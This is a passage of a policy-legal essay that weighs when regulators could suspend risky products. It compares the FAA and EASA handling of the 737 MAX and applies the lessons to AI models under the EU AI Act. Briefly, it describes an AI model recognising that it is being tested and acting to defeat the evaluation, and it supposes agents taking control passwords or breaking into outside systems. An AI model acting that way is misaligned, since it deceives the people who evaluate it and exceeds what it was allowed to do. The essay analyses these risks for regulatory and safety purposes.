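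On 3 December FAA staff calculated the risk that remained despite the directive. They projected more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over about 30 years if Boeing never repaired the software, according to House Transportation Committee staff, who investigated both crashes. By the end of that period the fleet would have grown to 4,800 aircraft. FAA staff assumed that only 1 in 100 pilots would fail to respond correctly. The agency expected a repair by July 2019.

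The chance of a crash before the repair was only about 2%, even though the projection seems to demand an immediate grounding (aviation's word for a suspension). The projection works out at roughly one crash for every 9,400 years of service by a single aircraft, and about 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would add up to some 200 such years. At 190 deaths per crash, that makes about four expected deaths. The later grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion (Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*). Even if seven months had cost only $2 billion, that would have been $500 million for each expected death, so a simple calculation of expected cost would have favored keeping the aircraft flying.

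That result depended on the guess about pilots. If one in four had failed to respond correctly, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 40%. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the fault in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that when he assessed another fault, FAA pilots gave him estimates that varied hugely. He said he settled on 1 in 100 himself.

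The FAA could also have checked its estimate against the crash that had prompted it. By October 2018 airlines had flown the MAX for about 17 months, and the fleet had accumulated perhaps 170 years of service. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time was less than 2%. Either Lion Air had been very unlucky or the estimate was too low. The FAA's best answer was that pilots now knew about the danger. Aerospace America reported that the agency's head later defended the decision by saying the FAA had believed the directive was enough.

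Officials also relied on the repair being quick. In late November 2018, a Boeing representative told American Airlines pilots that it might take six weeks. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing was working to finish it by 12 April when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

### Why EASA grounded the aircraft first

The day after the second crash, the FAA told other countries that it had no data to draw conclusions from. On the evening of 12 March it still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". By then China, Australia, Britain and several other countries had stopped the flights, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had suspended them across Europe.

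EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019) suspended flights because similar causes "cannot be excluded". EASA called the suspension an interim action until more information was available and skipped the full consultation because the matter was urgent. It explained in a revised order that airlines could fly each aircraft once, without paying passengers, to a place where mechanics could later repair it.

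The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after Boeing had shown FAA officials that the two flight paths were alike and investigators had found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS operates. The FAA (2019) order still mentioned only "some similarities" and the possibility of a shared cause. Boeing (2019) itself recommended suspending the whole fleet that day.

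The two agencies disagreed about how much evidence to require. EASA acted because it could not rule out a common cause, while the FAA waited for data that pointed to one. A new model had crashed twice in five months, and one crash involved a known software fault. These facts supported EASA's approach here, although applying it to every product would amount to demanding zero risk. Shepardson reported that some FAA engineers also wanted to ground the aircraft before their superiors did. On 12 March, one engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline. An official noted that this suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, but managers never reviewed the draft because it lacked detailed flight data.

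EASA deserves only limited credit, since it acted just one day before the FAA and had also let the MAX fly throughout the winter. Its director later admitted that it was "not doing enough" to assess American aircraft independently, according to Travel Weekly. The case shows how weighing costs against benefits can go wrong when an important figure is a guess. It cannot show that the European proportionality test causes delay, because the FAA was not applying that test.

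### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Tests can miss very rare failures, so a filter can appear to work as well as a suspension and make the suspension seem unnecessary. If each request has a probability p of getting past the filter, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Testers who see no failures in n requests can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

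*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI, reports a check that produced no false positives among 20 components but could still have had a false-positive rate of up to 13.9%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about three million trials. If a filter passes 10,000 tests without a failure and users then make ten million dangerous requests in a year, the filter could still let 3,000 of them through.

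*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that below a certain rate of harm, finding no harm in any feasible number of independent tests is not informative evidence of safety. Varying the questions does not help. The problem is worse if a model recognises that it is being tested and follows a single strategy throughout, because further tests then add little information.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial answer. Testers draw random inputs from the expected use of a system and keep updating an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a new kind of failure. They stop when the limit falls below a threshold chosen in advance. The rule is clear, but attackers do not choose their inputs at random, and a threshold of 1 in a million still requires millions of inputs.

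Testing each layer of protection separately can take far fewer trials than testing the whole system. Suppose a harmful request has to get past three filters, and each filter passes 300 tests without a failure. This shows that each fails less than about once in 100 attempts. If the filters fail independently, all three would fail on the same request less than about once in a million attempts, and showing this takes 900 tests. But if one trick defeats all three filters, as one flood can disable all of a reactor's pumps, the true rate may be close to 1 in 100.

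This problem is easier to address through legal reasoning than through statistics. An authority can reject a filter as an alternative to suspension by explaining why tests that found no failures prove little, much as the Commission rejected deflectors on sowing machines. However, a company could then never defeat a suspension at the necessity stage by offering a filter against very rare failures, and its only protection would be the balancing stage.

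### Danger without a first victim

A failure that has never happened is easy to dismiss as hypothetical. The remedy is to learn from near misses, events that could have caused a disaster. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its crew saved it by switching off the motor that moved the tail. A full report and proper investigation that night could have kept the aircraft on the ground.

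EU aviation law requires airlines to report events that could have endangered an aircraft if nobody had corrected them. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers only events that lead to actual harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

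Suppose an AI agent obtains the passwords to a water company's controls, and an engineer locks it out before it changes anything. The event probably does not meet this definition, although a regulator would learn more about the danger from it than from many harmless conversations.

The best reply is that courts do not require someone to be harmed before regulators act, as Pfizer shows. Regulators can also respond quickly to a near miss when they hear of one. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight without killing anyone, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. The damage to the aircraft was obvious, but when an AI agent nearly does serious damage, the company responsible for it may be the only one that knows.

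The lack of a duty to report near misses is therefore a bigger problem than the demand for evidence. Regulators could require such reports without lowering the standard of proof for a suspension. For example, a company would have to report that an agent had entered an outside system without permission, even if the agent did nothing there. The authority could then learn about the danger before a disaster, but it would still have to show why the event justified a restriction.

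### Twenty models with a small risk each

An authority usually assesses one product at a time. Suppose 20 AI models each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 2% in a year (1 − 0.999²⁰) and about 18% over ten years. An authority that considers 1 in 1,000 tolerable could approve every model separately and end up with a total risk that nobody would have accepted.

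Benefits add up across models, as risks do. If the 20 models serve different people and each is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause, then so are all 20 together. But if the models are similar, most users of the twentieth could switch to one of the others. They would lose little if it were suspended, and the yearly risk would fall by a full 1 in 1,000.

This argument works for models that might cause a disaster by themselves, as an agent might while trying to complete a task. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist group that wants to make a virus needs only one suitable model. Having twenty equally helpful models does not mean there are twenty times as many terrorists, and the authority would have to restrict all twenty to reduce the risk.

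Regulators could set a limit for the total risk and divide it among the models. If society accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance from all 20 models together, each may contribute 1 in 20,000. But nobody can measure a single model's risk that precisely, and the limit for each model would have to fall whenever a new one came out. Even aviation has not fully solved the problem. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), which reviewed the method behind the MAX estimate, found no documented rule for adding up the risks from several faults in one type of aircraft.

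A company can fairly object that an authority should not suspend its model because of what 19 competitors do. The rule against discrimination supports this objection, at least if the authority singles out one of 20 equally dangerous models without a reason. A legislature is better placed to limit the total risk, as the German parliament did when it set closing dates for all reactors.

### Who can go to court

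When an authority suspends a company's product, the company knows that it has suffered a loss, can estimate the amount and can afford a lawyer. People who would die in a future accident do not know that they would be its victims. An official who fears being sued may therefore prefer to do nothing. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach, but it does not give them a right to make the authority order a suspension.

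The main reply is that the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect life. Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004) concerned a rubbish tip next to slum housing in Istanbul. Experts had warned in 1991 that methane could explode there. The authorities did not install a system to remove the gas, and in 1993 an explosion buried several houses and killed 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had breached the right to life, because the authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk, and installing the system would not have placed an excessive burden on the state.

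The case shows that a state can be liable for ignoring a warning. If a government learns from reliable tests that an AI agent used in hospitals sometimes doubles the dose of a common drug, it cannot justify inaction on the grounds that no patient has died yet. But the Turkish residents won their case after the explosion, and their danger was much clearer than a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic. The duty also does not require a state to take every possible precaution, because it must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities.

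The same court went further in KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland (2024). An association of older Swiss women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes heatwaves more dangerous for them. The court held that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life, partly because it had not properly set a limit on its total greenhouse gas emissions. The court did not require proof that a particular emission would kill a particular woman.

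The judges let the association sue but rejected the complaints of four individual women, who had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. A group representing people at risk from AI might rely on the judgment, but the judges stressed the special features of climate change and relied on a broad scientific consensus about its dangers. There is no similar agreement about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The court also left Switzerland wide freedom to choose its measures, so even a successful group would be more likely to win a ruling that the state must regulate AI than one that it must suspend a particular model.

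The Commission's AI Office supervises the most advanced models, but nobody can sue the Commission directly in Strasbourg because the EU has not joined the Convention. The Charter also protects the right to life, but private individuals can sue an EU institution for failing to act only in narrow circumstances.

The threat of lawsuits from companies is smaller than it first appears. Pfizer failed to stop the antibiotic ban, and RWE won the Biblis case only after its reactor had closed for good. Courts have given authorities wide discretion to protect health. There is also no sign that fear of a lawsuit delayed the grounding of the 737 MAX. A cautious official may still fear a lawsuit that the authority would probably win, but better legal advice would help with that more than changing the proportionality test would.

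### Procedures that take longer than the harm

An AI agent can break into a network in hours, while a company may get ten working days to comment before the Commission restricts its model. If the Commission had to wait for those comments in every case, it would often act too late.

The law allowed EASA to postpone consultation, so it could issue the MAX directive and put it into effect on the same day. The AI Act has a similar exception for urgent cases.

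Informal talks may cause more delay than hearings. An authority can let months pass without ever deciding that the remaining danger is acceptable. In early December 2026, more than four months after the Commission began talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, it had not opened a formal investigation. About the same amount of time passed between the two MAX crashes. This does not prove that the Commission should have suspended a model, since both companies may have repaired their tests in the meantime.

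Authorities could deal with this by letting a product stay in use only until a set date. In December 2018 the FAA could have allowed the MAX to fly until the end of January, when Boeing's six weeks would have passed. If there was still no repair, it would have had to ground the aircraft or explain in writing why another extension was safe. A set date would make an authority keep checking whether a product was still safe, much as the French court's ruling on TikTok made a government keep checking whether a block was still necessary.

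### The victims of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market until it is certain the drug is safe protects some patients from side effects, but others die of the disease the drug would have treated. If the principle forbids any measure that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and delaying it.

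The victims of a precaution are often as hard to identify as the victims of inaction. If an authority suspends an AI model that finds flaws in hospital software, criminals may later use a flaw that the model would have found, and the patients harmed will never know that the suspension contributed. This difficulty weakens the argument about access to courts, because a company that challenges a suspension may also be defending people who cannot sue for themselves.

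Sunstein's argument is a reason to compare the dangers on both sides, not to prefer inaction. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, most passengers could take another aircraft, so the grounding mainly cost money. Suspending a model that doctors use in an area with too few specialists might harm patients more than leaving it in use would.

### Automatic suspensions

A legislature could require a short suspension whenever certain events occur, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside system. Officials would not have to overcome their hesitation, and the company would know the rule in advance. The legislature would already have done part of the balancing, as with the ban on nudification apps.

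Such a rule can make sense even if most alarms are false. If a week's suspension costs 70 million euros and prevents 2 billion euros of harm whenever the alarm is genuine, it is worth the cost if at least about one alarm in 29 is genuine. The rule should also allow a restriction instead of a suspension where a restriction would remove the danger.

The main drawback is that companies would have a reason to hide incidents. A company that reports a break-in would be unable to offer its product for a week, while a competitor that keeps quiet would lose nothing. The law could offer a shorter suspension to companies that report promptly and impose large fines for concealment, but this would work only if investigators had a reasonable chance of finding hidden incidents.

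A two-week automatic suspension also would not have prevented the Ethiopian crash. It would have ended in mid-November 2018, before Boeing had a fix. The aircraft would have stayed on the ground only if the FAA had renewed the order, and the FAA would have based that decision on the same mistaken assumptions about pilots.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

A threshold can stop officials from lowering their standards when a measure becomes expensive. The FAA already had one, which, according to The Columbian, required at least a directive for any risk above 0.02 expected crashes over the life of a fleet. The MAX scored 15.4, or 770 times the threshold, but the FAA had already issued a directive with instructions for pilots, so the threshold did not require it to do more.

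An AI threshold should therefore specify which measure applies at each level of risk. The law might require a filter above one level and a suspension above a higher one. The threshold should also account for near-term risk. To judge how urgent a repair was, the FAA used the fleet's risk over the next 90 days and the time left until the total risk would reach the agency's guideline, as the National Academies explain. These figures would help an authority decide whether it can wait for a company to finish a new safeguard.

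The National Academies also found that the FAA's guidance compared only the best estimate with the threshold, and recommended considering the whole range of uncertainty. If the whole range is below the threshold, the authority can accept the risk with reasonable confidence, and if it is above, the authority can reject the risk. If the range crosses the threshold, the authority should collect more data or rely more on other protections, such as a reliable backup.

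Suppose an AI model is allowed at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The best estimate is 1 in 3,000, but experts consider anything from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000 plausible. A rule based only on the best estimate would clear the model, while one based only on the worst plausible figure would suspend it. Under the second rule, a company whose experts admitted how little they knew could almost never avoid suspension. The better response is to require a filter or a decisive test at once and set a date for a new decision.

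### Shifting the burden of proof

The law could instead require the provider to prove that its model is safe. For very rare harms, neither the provider nor the authority can run enough tests to prove its case, so whoever bears the full burden of proof loses.

The MAX shows how a suspension can shift that burden. Before the grounding, the FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was dangerous, but afterwards Boeing had to persuade regulators that it was safe. About 20 EASA experts worked on the aircraft for some 20 months before the agency was ready to let it return (EASA, 2020). During that time, Boeing and the authorities found other problems, including flight computers that failed to start properly, wires too close together, and rags and tools in the fuel tanks of undelivered aircraft. The long review made the aircraft safer, but the same shift could keep a harmless AI model off the market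 for months if nobody has agreed on what evidence would be enough.

A more limited shift in the burden of proof would be fairer. After a specific warning sign, the provider would have to give the authority its test results, identify the cause and show that its repair works. If it failed to do so by the deadline, the authority could presume that the fault remained and restrict the affected functions. The provider would have to prove the facts it knows best, without having to prove that a catastrophe is impossible.

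### Sunstein's rule for irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein himself accepts some precaution. He argues that when a harm would be irreversible, society should be willing to pay something extra to keep its options open while it learns more. When a harm would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, he thinks it can be reasonable to choose the measure whose worst outcome is least bad, provided the measure does not cost too much or create a similar danger.

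The first part fits AI models that anyone can download. Once a company has published such a model, an authority cannot get every copy back. If a month of testing could reveal whether the model helps people make viruses, delaying publication until then may be worth much more than the same delay for a chatbot on the company's own servers, which the company can switch off later. But an epidemic that began while the chatbot was being tested would also be irreversible, so the authority should still give that danger some weight.

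The rule for catastrophic harm is harder to apply. Almost any new technology has an imaginable worst case, and so does suspending a model that might have helped find a vaccine. Unless the rule first required evidence of a plausible route to the catastrophe, it would justify whatever measure the authority preferred. The rule also should not apply merely because estimates are rough. Experts who put the yearly chance of catastrophe between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 are very uncertain, but the authority can still use their estimates in its calculations.

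Authorities can include both ideas in the balancing step by stating how much extra weight they give to avoiding an irreversible catastrophe. For the invented virus model, the benefits of suspension outweighed its drawbacks if the yearly chance of an epidemic was above about 1 in 1,400. Doubling the weight given to such a disaster would lower that threshold to about 1 in 2,800. The company could then challenge the extra weight separately from the risk estimate, and a court could see which of the two had decided the case.
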